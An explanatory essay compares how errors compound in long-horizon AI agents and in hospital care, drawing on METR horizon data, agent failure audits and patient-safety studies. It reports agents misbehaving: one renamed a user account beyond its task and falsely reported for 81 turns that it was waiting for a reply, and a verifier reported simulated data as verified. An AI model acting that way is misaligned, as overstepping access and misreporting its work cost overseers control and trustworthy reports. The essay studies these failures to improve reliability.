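# Managing compounding errors in long-horizon AI agents: lessons from multistep clinical care

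## What long agent tasks and hospital care have in common

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing actions, using tools and reading the results. Companies now give agents tasks that take hundreds of steps, such as rebuilding software or moving a database. Tasks this long can suffer from what engineers call compounding errors, where an early mistake spoils much of the later work because the agent treats its earlier results as correct.

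Errors can also compound in hospitals, where many people deal with a patient between the first complaint and the treatment, and most of them work from what a colleague wrote down. Researchers have tested remedies for decades, from checklists and double checks to the I-PASS handoff programme, after which nine hospitals recorded fewer preventable injuries to patients. Agent designers have a much shorter record to draw on, and how much they can borrow from hospitals depends on how similar the two kinds of work are.

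### How an agent works through a long task

The model in an agent only takes in and produces text, so it depends on the software around it, called the harness, to open files or query databases. The harness sends the model the goal, a list of tools and a record of events so far. The model replies with reasoning and an action, such as a command to count the rows in a table. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the record and starts the next round. Each round is a step, and a complete attempt at the task is a run. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, also count retries, stored notes and the coordination of several agents as work of the harness. They report a recurring finding that the same model completes longer tasks with a better harness.

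A model's context is the text it can see when it chooses its next step. Context has a size limit, and a long run can fill it. The harness then uses compaction, which replaces the long record with a summary, often written by the model itself. Later steps lose whatever the summary leaves out, unless the agent saved it in a file and has a reason to reopen that file. An agent can also delegate part of the work to a subagent, which is another instance of a model with a fresh context. The main agent sees the subagent's report but usually little of the work behind it.

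A larger context window would not solve the problem. Chen and colleagues distinguish the number of decisions a task requires from the amount of text a model can take in at once, because a harness can run a very long task within a short context if it summarises aggressively enough, at some risk to correctness. In the failures they describe, agents lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done, or drift away from their original goal.

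### How long the tasks now are

The usual measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A time horizon is the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, that an agent can complete at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR hires skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. If difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, the curve has the form

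P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and b governs how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the agent succeeds half the time. With b = 1 it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long.

The figure measures how difficult a task is, not how many hours an agent can run unattended, as people often assume. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. In this kind of work, errors in one step can also carry over into later steps.

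METR's latest measurements, published on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), add much longer tasks to a suite that METR had considered unreliable above 16 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays reporting by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. If the work-week figure is a 50% horizon, METR's usual headline measure, the models still fail half of their runs on tasks of that length.

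The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. In March 2026, Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A horizon estimated at one 40-hour work week could then be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours. Task difficulty for AI also doesn't rise evenly with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems that difficulty hardly changes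 between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and climbs steadily after that, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A larger concern for anyone delegating real work is that most of METR's established tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, the staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. OpenAI measured its own researchers' use of agents in *Research acceleration* (2026), and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents finished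 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Models that can handle a week's worth of self-contained work may therefore still fail to finish about half of the real tasks that would take a person an afternoon.

### From first complaint to treatment

A woman comes to an emergency department with a fever and a pain in her side. A triage nurse writes down her complaint, takes her temperature and blood pressure, and decides how urgently she needs a doctor. The doctor asks about her history, examines her, and orders blood and urine tests. When the results come back, the doctor diagnoses a kidney infection and prescribes an antibiotic. A pharmacist reviews the prescription and a nurse gives the drug. In the evening the day team hands her over to the night team, who watch whether the fever falls and reconsider if it does not. For common conditions, hospitals write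 down the expected order of these steps in a plan called a clinical pathway.

James Reason, a psychologist whose work shaped the study of accidents, defined error as "the failure of planned actions to achieve their desired goal", as quoted in *Creating European guidelines for Chiropractic Incident Reporting and Learning Systems (CIRLS)*. Suppose the triage nurse means to record the woman's penicillin allergy and forgets. The nurse has made an error, whatever happens next. If the pharmacist finds the allergy in an old record and stops the prescription, the hospital has had a near miss, an error that could have harmed the patient but did not. If she receives penicillin and her throat swells, she has suffered an adverse event, which is harm caused by care rather than by the illness. Many errors harm nobody, and an adverse event can occur without an error, as when a patient with no known allergy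 reacts badly to a well-chosen drug.

Agent runs need the same distinctions, but the usual scoring does not make them. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research, points out that an agent may complete a task while taking unnecessary risks, and that standard success measures will not penalise it. These measures would count such a run as a success, whereas a hospital would call it a near miss.

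### Reason's model of imperfect defences

Reason pictured safety as a row of slices of Swiss cheese. As Perneger (2005) explains in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, each slice is a barrier between a hazard and the patient, with holes that open and close at random. Harm follows when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes are active errors, such as the nurse's omission, and others are latent errors, which were in the system before anyone made a slip. *Patient safety and patient assessment in pre-hospital care*, a protocol for a study of ambulance care, gives poorly adapted equipment and bad working schedules as examples of latent errors. An agent has latent errors too, such as a brief that leaves out something everyone at the firm knows, or a harness that cuts off long outputs without warning.

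The Swiss cheese model shifts attention from the person who made an error to the system that let it through. It also suggests more remedies than people tend to notice. Perneger surveyed 85 professionals who said they knew the model well. Asked how to make care safer, 89% chose plugging a hole and only 32% chose adding a slice. Just 16% recognised that a procedure that softens the consequences of an error is also a slice. The percentages are rough, since the respondents were volunteers and Perneger's own reading of the model determined the correct answers, but the neglect of recovery is relevant to anyone designing an agent run entirely around prevention.

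The weak part of the Swiss cheese model is its assumption that the holes in the safeguards are random. Two checks that each miss one error in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their misses are independent, but the second check adds nothing if it misses the same errors as the first. AHRQ PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US government health agency, describes how this happens in surgery. The surgeon's prior knowledge of the patient, the label on the X-ray film, and a mark on the skin should all help prevent an operation on the wrong side. In an emergency, the surgeon may be meeting the patient for the first time, a hurried technician may mislabel the film, and staff may rush or skip the marking. Haste can therefore weaken all three safeguards at once, which accident analysts call a common failure mode.

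Reason's earlier drawings might have made the danger easier to spot. According to Perneger, the 1997 version showed workplace factors contributing to the weaknesses, but the famous 2000 version left out those causal pathways. They matter for the woman with the kidney infection because the doctor, the pharmacist and the bedside nurse may all check for allergies, but if they all look at the same empty box on the triage form, their three checks protect her no more than one would.

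### How far the comparison holds

Long agent tasks and hospital care both run on partial information, and in both, people or programs act on conclusions that someone else reached. Those conclusions also tend to sound more certain as they are passed on. "Possible kidney infection" at noon can become "kidney infection" by the evening handover, and an agent's compaction summary can turn "these two fields probably match" into "the fields match". In both settings, harm may appear long after the error that caused it. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* describes small early errors in agent runs that cascade into severe late failures, with harm that is hard to trace to its source.

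*Asclepius* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents work a shift in a simulated emergency department. Patients arrive at staggered times, deteriorate at thresholds the agent cannot see, and compete for beds and staff. Agents built on leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could reach the correct diagnosis and still fail to turn it into complete and timely treatment, which the paper calls an execution gap. Better diagnosis alone would not have closed that gap, and it would not close it on a real ward either.

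An engineer can save an agent's state at step 30, then return to it after a failure or start ten copies from it and compare the results. Nobody can do this with a patient. It makes experiments easier to run and some errors nearly harmless. But restoring a saved state resets only the agent, not what it has changed elsewhere. It can't unsend an email, and a deleted file is lost unless someone kept a backup.

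Copies of a model also share its faults. METR looked at tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to the 50% horizon of an agent running GPT-5, a model from 2025. The agent succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks and failed on every run for another third. The outcome varied only on the remaining third, so for many failures a rerun would not have helped. A reviewer built on the same model may well make the same mistakes, especially if it reads the same summary. Two doctors who trained together and read the same chart also share blind spots, but at least one of them can examine the patient.

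Some of what hospitals have learned concerns night shifts, interruptions and junior clinicians' reluctance to contradict senior ones. Remedies that work by reducing clinicians' fatigue have no obvious counterpart in software. The closest thing to fatigue in an agent is a crowded context, and starting a fresh session can clear it at any time, though this requires a handoff.

Patients sometimes recover on their own. The body can clear an infection despite the wrong antibiotic, whereas a wrong figure in a database stays wrong until someone corrects it. Patients can also get worse while they wait, which billing records do not. For both reasons, a fall in adverse events doesn't imply an equal fall in failed runs. Clinical trials are more useful for learning which parts of a chain lose information, and whether busy people keep using a fix, than for estimating how much an agent would benefit.

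### A run of 100 steps

Suppose a firm asks an agent to move its billing records from an old system to a new one, and the run takes 100 steps.

| Steps | Stage | What the agent does | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | Read the brief | Reads the instructions and samples both systems | The firm's description of its own data |
| 11–30 | Map fields | Decides which old field supplies each new one | Its reading of the brief |
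| 31–60 | Convert | Writes and runs scripts that rewrite the records | The field map |
| 61–90 | Load | Puts the records into the new system and compares counts and totals | The converted files |
| 91–100 | Delete | Erases the old copy | The result of the load comparison |

At the first handoff, after step 30, a fresh session takes over with the field map and a note. At the second, after step 60, another session takes over to load the records and delete the old copy. The firm has no other backup, so the last stage is irreversible. Even if each step independently had a 1% chance of going wrong, about 63% of such runs would contain at least one mistake.

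Suppose the old system stores a refund as a positive amount, with the letter R in a separate field that the brief does not mention. The agent makes its first mistake at step 17, when it maps the amount but drops the R field because it sees no use for it. The conversion scripts inherit the error and turn every refund into a charge, across thousands of records. During loading, the agent compares the number of records in the two systems and the sums of their amount fields. Both match, because neither check takes the letter R into account. The checks look like two slices of cheese, but the misreading at step 17 has put the same hole in both. Up to step 90, the firm could still find the fault in the old records and convert them again. By step 100 the old records are gone, and the firm starts billing customers for money it owes them.

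## Tracing where errors enter and how far they travel

The agent made the error at step 17, then carried it into the new system through more than 70 steps of competent work. When the billing firm's customers start to complain, its staff will probably look first at the deletion that ended the run or the load comparison that passed the bad data, though neither produced the error. If the firm responds by counting the records twice before it deletes anything, its next migration can fail in the same way.

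An audit traces the path from the first mistake to the damage, to show the firm where a check would have helped and what the checker would have needed to look at. Doctors have audited medical errors this way for more than 20 years. In 2026, several research groups did the same with thousands of agent runs.

### How to audit a failed run

An auditor needs the complete record of the run, including the agent's reasoning and the output of every tool, because a summary may leave out the step that matters. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, wrote a protocol with 38 fields for each failed run. Four tasks form the core of it:

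1. Find the first mistake. Start where the failure became visible and work back to the earliest wrong step whose consequences reach it.
2. Follow each reuse. List every later step that read, copied or acted on the wrong result, and note where the result sat at the time: in the context, in a file, in a message to another agent or in an outside system.
3. List the evidence against it. Collect everything in the record that contradicted the mistake before the failure. For each item, note whether an agent acted on it, acknowledged it and carried on, received it without comment, or never saw it.
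4. Name the check that could have seen it. Work out what information the check would have needed, at which step, and whether anyone could still have undone the damage at that point.

The hard part of finding where errors enter is deciding what counts as an error. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) count a step as a mistake only if it commits the agent to something, leads away from a solution, and was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point. The last condition means the agent isn't judged on information it didn't have. Auditors should fix a definition like this before they count anything, because the choice can greatly change the result. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Rahman and colleagues found a mistake in 23% of successful runs. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used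 a broader definition on the same benchmark and found at least one error in 71%.

The protocol also classifies the first mistake by its cause, because the remedy depends on it. The mistake is a specification fault if the brief was defective and the agent could not have known, and a fabrication if the agent asserted something it had never looked up. The agent may also have misread or dropped something it saw, or made a poor decision with adequate information.

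In one example, set in a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent had administrator rights, and instead of searching the directory for Turner, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Its first mistake was renaming the account. After that, it relied on the false belief that it had asked Turner until the run ended, although two of its own observations contradicted this. A rule against editing user accounts would have prevented the renaming, and checking the message's recipient would have ended the wait. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have changed the account name back.

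### What doctors found when they traced errors

In *A String of Mistakes*, Woolf, Kuzel and colleagues (2004) analysed 75 anonymous error reports from 18 American family doctors. The four researchers coded each report separately, then met until they agreed on which events were errors and which error had led to which. They counted an act as an error only if it was wrong regardless of what came before or after it, and they called an incident a cascade only if one error caused another. Of the 75 incidents, 58 (77%) were cascades, with two to four errors each. In one, a practice attached the wrong patient's laboratory report to a form letter. The doctor did not check whose results they were and misjudged the patient's blood fats. The practice then sent the patient the wrong information, and treatment started late.

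Failures of communication, such as a missing record or a mishandled message, made up 80% of the errors that started cascades, while mistakes in treatment or diagnosis made up 83% of the final errors. Woolf and colleagues argue that in many of these incidents, even the most experienced clinician would have made the same mistake from the same flawed facts. Someone who counted only the final errors would miss this and conclude that doctors need better judgement.

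The doctors chose which errors to report and could describe only what they knew about, so the 77% is not an estimate for family practice as a whole. Woolf and colleagues presented the study as a test of the method. The study also gives a reason to distrust self-reports. In 30 cases the doctors described harm to the patient in their own accounts, but they acknowledged it in only 13 when asked directly on the form.

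Dentistry teachers have since used the method on errors in root-canal training. They argue in *Breaking the error chain with SEE* that it improves on ordinary root cause analysis because it also finds the middle links of the chain, which are often easier to fix than the origin. The same is likely to hold for agents. For example, a firm can test a field map before anyone builds on it, even though it can't prevent every misreading of a brief.

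Serious failures usually need more than one thing to go wrong. In *Missed and delayed diagnoses in the ambulatory setting*, Gandhi, Kachalia and Thomas (2006) reviewed 307 closed malpractice claims from four insurers and judged that 181 involved a diagnostic error that harmed an outpatient. The median case contained three breakdowns in the diagnostic process, so a typical case offered several chances to stop the error. In 55% of cases a doctor failed to order an appropriate test, and in 45% nobody made a proper plan for follow-up.

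Those chances may look more obvious in a claims file than they did in the clinic. The reviewers knew that the patient had come to harm and could see how the claim had ended. It is hard to judge a doctor fairly when you know that the lump was cancer and the doctor did not. Malpractice claims also leave out cases in which a second clinician caught the first one's error in time. An audit of failed agent runs has both problems.

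The stage at which an error enters affects whether anyone catches it. In *Incidence of Adverse Drug Events and Potential Adverse Drug Events* (1995), David Bates and colleagues followed about 4,000 admissions to two Boston hospitals over six months, using staff reports and daily chart reviews. Staff intercepted 48% of the errors made in ordering a drug and none of those made in giving it. A pharmacist and a nurse can catch a bad order before the patient gets the drug, but nobody checks the nurse who gives it. The study's method may explain part of the difference, because a pharmacist who stops a bad order leaves a record, while a nurse who nearly gives the wrong drug may tell no one.

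Many later steps in an agent run could also catch an early error, but they seldom add separate knowledge the way a pharmacist does.

An early statement can also change what people look for afterwards. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (2023), Dan Ly and colleagues examined the records of about 108,000 patients with heart failure who came to US Veterans Affairs emergency departments short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lungs. Doctors tested about 13% of these patients for a clot. When the triage note gave heart failure as the reason for the visit, the rate was 4.6 percentage points lower after statistical adjustment, and any tests done came about 15 minutes later.

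The study found no significant difference in how often clots turned up in the two groups over the next 30 days. This counts against the explanation that nurses wrote "heart failure" for patients who really did look less likely to have a clot. The triage notes were also accurate, since all of these patients had heart failure. An auditor who searches an agent's record only for false statements could miss this kind of influence, such as when a plan names one plausible cause of a fault and the agent stops looking for others.

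### Where agents make their first mistake

Rahman and colleagues studied 2,518 agent runs: 1,851 on Terminal-Bench, which they call computer use, 565 on repairs to real software projects, and 102 on biological data analysis. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run. They agreed well on its location, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

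In failed runs, computer-use agents made their first mistake at a median of step 7, and the median run lasted 24 steps. Coding agents made theirs later, at a median of step 14, in runs with a median length of 23 steps. A check near the start would therefore have come too early to catch the first mistake in many of the coding runs.

Zhao and colleagues also placed the decisive error, the one that determined the eventual failure, at step 7 in 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench. By about step 12, half of the runs had passed the point after which the agent never recovered. The first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16. The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was a single step, so in the typical run the agent had very little time to correct itself. That point is judged in hindsight, though, and a different agent might still have recovered after it.

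The two groups' agreement on step 7 is weaker support than it looks, because both took many of their runs from the same public collection, CodeTracer. Zhao and colleagues also had a language model draft the labels before two people checked them. The reviewers agreed closely with each other, but both had read the same draft, which can bias a reviewer's judgment much as a triage note can bias a doctor's. Most of the agents in both studies ran on models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so their failure rates are weak evidence of how often the newest models fail.

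Zhao and colleagues describe a run in which an early error stayed hidden. At step 2, an agent tried to move into a project folder. The command failed without printing anything, so the agent assumed it had worked and built an entire website in the wrong place. The mistake surfaced only at step 23, when the version-control program reported that there was no project there. Printing the current folder's path at step 3 would have exposed it.

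Mistakes like this one were more common than failures of skill. In 58% of the failed runs, the agent had or could easily have obtained the information it needed, but ignored, forgot or misread it. Unverified assumptions were the largest single group, at 31% of all decisive errors. A lack of knowledge or ability accounted for 33%, and obstacles in the environment for most of the rest.

As in the family doctors' reports, the most common first errors differ from the most common errors overall. Rahman and colleagues had language models sort 6,967 mistakes by type. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetitions, made up 45% of all mistakes but only 24% of first mistakes. Errors of reasoning and planning made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first mistakes. An engineer who addressed only the most frequent error messages would mostly be fixing the effects of earlier mistakes.

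### What happens after the first mistake

Agents were much more likely to take a wrong step after a wrong one than after a correct one. In coding, the error rate was 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one, and in computer use it was 5.3% and 58.1%. Inherited errors, meaning wrong steps caused by an earlier mistake, also made up a larger share of mistakes as runs went on. The share that were fresh, rather than inherited, fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third.

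These numbers show that errors come in bursts, but they do not prove that each error causes the next. If each step depended only on the one before it, a burst would last about 1.7 steps in coding and 2.4 in computer use. The agent then returns to steps that are correct in themselves but often build on a result that is still wrong. Difficult tasks produce more errors of every kind, and a step that builds on a wrong result may itself count as wrong. However, models also tend to become less accurate when their context already contains errors.

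In about 84% of the failed coding and computer-use runs, the last step was labeled correct. Rahman and colleagues call these failures silent. The figure is less surprising given that about 96% of all coding steps and 89% of all computer-use steps were labeled correct. Even so, looking only at the last step reveals little about whether a run succeeded.

Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs with an identifiable first mistake. The rate was roughly three-quarters for coding agents and less than one-fifth for computer-use agents.

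The coding agents did better even though they noticed their first mistake less often. They overlooked it in their reasoning in 76% of cases, while the computer-use agents usually noticed theirs. Within each kind of work, noticing made almost no difference to recovery. Coding agents recovered in 76% of runs whether or not they noticed, and computer-use agents recovered in 18% of runs if they noticed and 16% if they did not.

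Rahman and colleagues credit the feedback that coding agents receive. Software projects usually come with tests, and a failed test exposes a fault even when the agent did not suspect one. They present the comparison as provisional, and the two sets of tasks also differ in other ways. Still, their explanation fits the hospital drug study, in which errors were easiest to intercept while someone with separate information still had to handle the order. A designer who has to choose would probably do better to give an agent a test its work can fail than to tell it to watch for mistakes.

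### Evidence that nobody used

Many failed runs contain evidence that the agent could have used to catch its mistake. Wang and colleagues applied their protocol to 95 failed runs, nearly all of them by teams of agents answering research questions. The median first mistake came 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the mistake before the run failed, and in almost half of these the evidence was already there when the agent made the mistake.

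Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 of the 68 runs. In 41, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it but did not act on it. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

Detection rarely helped in these runs either. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, and agents responded to a problem in 34, usually with a new plan or another attempt. None of the responses fully removed the mistake. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the agent repeated the same cycle with slight changes.

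All of these runs failed, so they can't show how often agents ignore evidence in general. A run in which the agent used the evidence well would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. Zhao and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found that visible error signals appeared about equally often, in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. Among runs with a signal, agents responded in time in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. Timing explains part of this gap, because in failed runs the first signal often came after the point of no return.

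For each failure, Wang and colleagues also recorded which checks could have detected the mistake in time. Several checks can apply to the same run.

| Check | What it does | Share of the 95 runs it could have reached |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge | Reads evidence that the worker did not use | 74% |
| Task contract | Fixes the goal, limits and acceptance criteria before the run starts | 67% |
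| Check against the environment | Compares a belief with the actual files, pages or records before the agent acts on it | 43% |
| Stall rule | Stops a run that has ceased to make progress | 40% |
| Source rule | Keeps a record of where each stored fact came from | 38% |
| Human review | Puts the proposed action and its evidence in front of a person | 33% |
| Tests | Compare the result with a fixed requirement | 21% |

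Restoring the agent to a saved state just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the brief or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have run into it again.

The percentages in the table are judgements about what might have worked, because nobody reran the agents with the checks in place. Claude, a language model, made all the annotations, and the study did not measure its agreement with human annotators using the same protocol. This matters because the best of the six models that Rahman and colleagues tested found the exact first mistake in fewer than a third of coding and computer-use runs. It is also a slight concern that Claude gave its highest rating to a check that another language model would usually perform.

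Existing human labels give the annotations some outside support. For 88 of the runs, these labels mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. The model placed the first mistake within one step of the human label in 59% of those runs. It chose an earlier step in 37 runs and a later one in 11. An earlier choice is not necessarily wrong, because the false belief may have entered the plan before an agent acted on it.

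One of the study's findings comes from a text search of the original records and does not depend on the annotator. In 26 of 58 runs by one system, a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25, the existing labels attributed the failure to another agent, usually the one that browsed the web. An auditor should therefore confirm that an agent produced the failed result before looking for the step at fault.

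### Failures with no single turning point

In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, annotators found no single step where the run went wrong. The share was 50% in coding, 43% in computer use and 28% in the biological analyses. These runs failed gradually, through several weak decisions. The 30.5% recovery rate excludes them, so it covers only failures that an auditor can trace to one step.

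Even when a first mistake exists, it may not be the only cause of the failure. In 34 of their 95 runs, Wang and colleagues recorded a second, unrelated fault that also contributed to the failure, and some of the family doctors' incidents began with two or three separate errors. If an auditor stops at the first plausible cause, the firm may fix one fault and leave another that would have made the run fail by itself.

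The mix of causes may also change as tasks get longer. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in a controlled way, either by inserting necessary stages or by joining several tasks. They collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As the tasks grew longer, poor planning and forgotten constraints became the main causes of failure. A language model classified the failures, after its classifications closely matched those of human experts on a trial set of 40 runs.

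Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, put only 1.2% of mistakes under memory and context. Much of the difference may come from how each group defines its categories. If an agent reads a constraint at step 5 and breaks it at step 60, one group may call that forgetting and another bad planning. The two models Rahman and colleagues used to classify mistakes agreed reasonably well on broad families, with a kappa of 0.66, but poorly on the exact type, with a kappa of 0.30. Counts of detailed error types are therefore a poor basis for choosing a remedy.

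When a failure has no turning point, the auditor can still do the last two tasks, which are to list the evidence that nobody used and to find the earliest point at which an observer could have known that the run was off course. The auditor will then have a stretch of steps where a review would have been useful. This is less precise than a first mistake, but a designer can still use it to decide roughly where to put a checkpoint.

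### An audit of the billing run

Suppose the firm's auditor reads the full record of the billing run, and it contains two warnings that nobody acted on.

| Step | What the record shows | What the auditor writes down |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | The agent samples the new system, where a test refund appears as −40.00 | Evidence that refunds need a minus sign; in context, never mentioned |
| 17 | The agent maps the amount and drops the field that holds the letter R | First mistake |
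| 30 | The note to the next session lists the R field as unused | First reuse, now stated as a fact |
| 44 | A conversion script warns that it is discarding a field with 3,112 entries | Evidence acknowledged; the agent cites the note and carries on |
| 60 | The second handoff passes on the converted files | Reuse across every refund |
| 75 | Record counts and totals match | A check that could not see the error |
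| 91 | Deletion begins | The chance to recover starts to disappear |
| After the run | A customer disputes a bill | First visible sign |

How the auditor should classify the mistake depends on the entry for step 8. The agent had seen that the new system stores refunds as negative amounts, so it had reason to ask how the old system distinguished refunds from charges. On that evidence, dropping the R field was a poor decision. If the sample had contained no refunds and nothing else had explained the letter, the agent might have had no way to know what it meant, and the fault would be in the brief.

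The first handoff made the second warning easier to dismiss. The session that received the warning at step 44 had no record of the negative refund at step 8, only a note that the field was unused, and the warning seemed consistent with that note. Someone who had seen both the refund and the warning might have caught the error.

A useful check can't rely on the field map, because the map contains the mistake. The old system's software uses the letter R when it calculates what a customer owes, so the firm could have converted a small batch of accounts straight after step 30 and compared the balances in the two systems. The balances would have differed for any account with a refund, and the firm could have fixed the mistake then by changing one line in the field map. Comparing all accounts at step 90 would still have caught the mistake in time, but the firm would have had to convert and load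 everything again. A sentence in the brief about how the old system records refunds would have taken less work than either check. Returning the agent to its state at step 16 would not have been enough on its own, because it would have faced the same choice, still without an explanation of the letter.

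## Calculating how errors accumulate and what a checkpoint is worth

Comparing customers' balances after step 30 would have saved the billing run, but the firm knows that only in hindsight. Before a run starts, it has to decide how many checkpoints to pay for and where to put them without knowing which step will go wrong. At each checkpoint, a person or program examines the work before it may continue. A rough calculation can show how much each checkpoint is likely to help and what that depends on.

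### If every step carried the same risk

Suppose each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and any mistake ruins the run. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability

P(success) = (1 − e)^n

With 99% accuracy per step, a run of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, and the odds drop below even at 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest run an agent can complete at a chosen success rate s:

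H = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

For small error rates, the 50% length (the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing without error) is about 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it increases the 50% length from 69 steps to about 690. To complete 100 steps nine times out of ten, an agent needs an error rate of about 0.1% per step or lower.

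Neither assumption holds in practice, because agents recover from some mistakes and their mistakes tend to come in bursts. The formula is still a useful baseline, because how real runs differ from it shows what a checkpoint has to do.

### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

Most firms don't know their agent's error rate per step, but they may know the model's 50% time horizon from METR, which is the length of task it completes half the time. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), a paper for the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate the horizon for other success rates. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured in the time a human would need. The success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling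 the length of a task squares the success rate. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth.

A constant risk of failure fitted METR's early data on agents about as well as METR's own curve did, with one parameter fewer. It fitted people less well. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant risk would imply about 6% success at 12 hours, but they managed more than 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures, or that the curve might combine results from people of different ability.

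In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant risk for agents too. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the risk rise or fall as a task goes on. If h is the 50% horizon, the curve is

P(success) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The risk of failure is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimate of k was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. On a task twice as long as the 50% horizon, a k of 0.6 gives 35% success, compared with 25% under a constant risk. But agents fail short tasks more often than Ord's first model predicted.

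METR's data compare different tasks, so the falling risk may reflect a mix of easy and hard tasks rather than agents getting more careful as they work. Suppose half of a firm's tasks carry a 0.2% risk per step and half carry 1.8%. The average is 1%, but 49% of 100-step runs succeed, compared with 37% if every task carried the average risk. Of the runs that survive the first 100 steps, 71% would also survive the next 100, because most of them are on easy tasks. This explanation is plausible because on many of METR's tasks, GPT-5 succeeds either every time or never.

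The choice of curve matters most to anyone who needs high reliability. For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the constant-risk curve gives a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes, while the Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives about 2 minutes. Ord notes that METR's curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long as the Weibull one, although both fit the data about equally well. They differ on very short tasks, where there is least evidence, because telling a 99% success rate from a 98% one takes roughly a thousand runs and few benchmarks have that many on such tasks. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and Chen and colleagues list as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks. A firm that needs 99% reliability should therefore measure its own agent on its own work.

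### Why errors depend on earlier errors

Inherited errors may explain part of why mistakes come in bursts. Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors in an agent's record also make it worse at new steps. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most models almost always got the first turn right, but even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had a 50% chance of making a mistake within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have reached 50% until turn 69.

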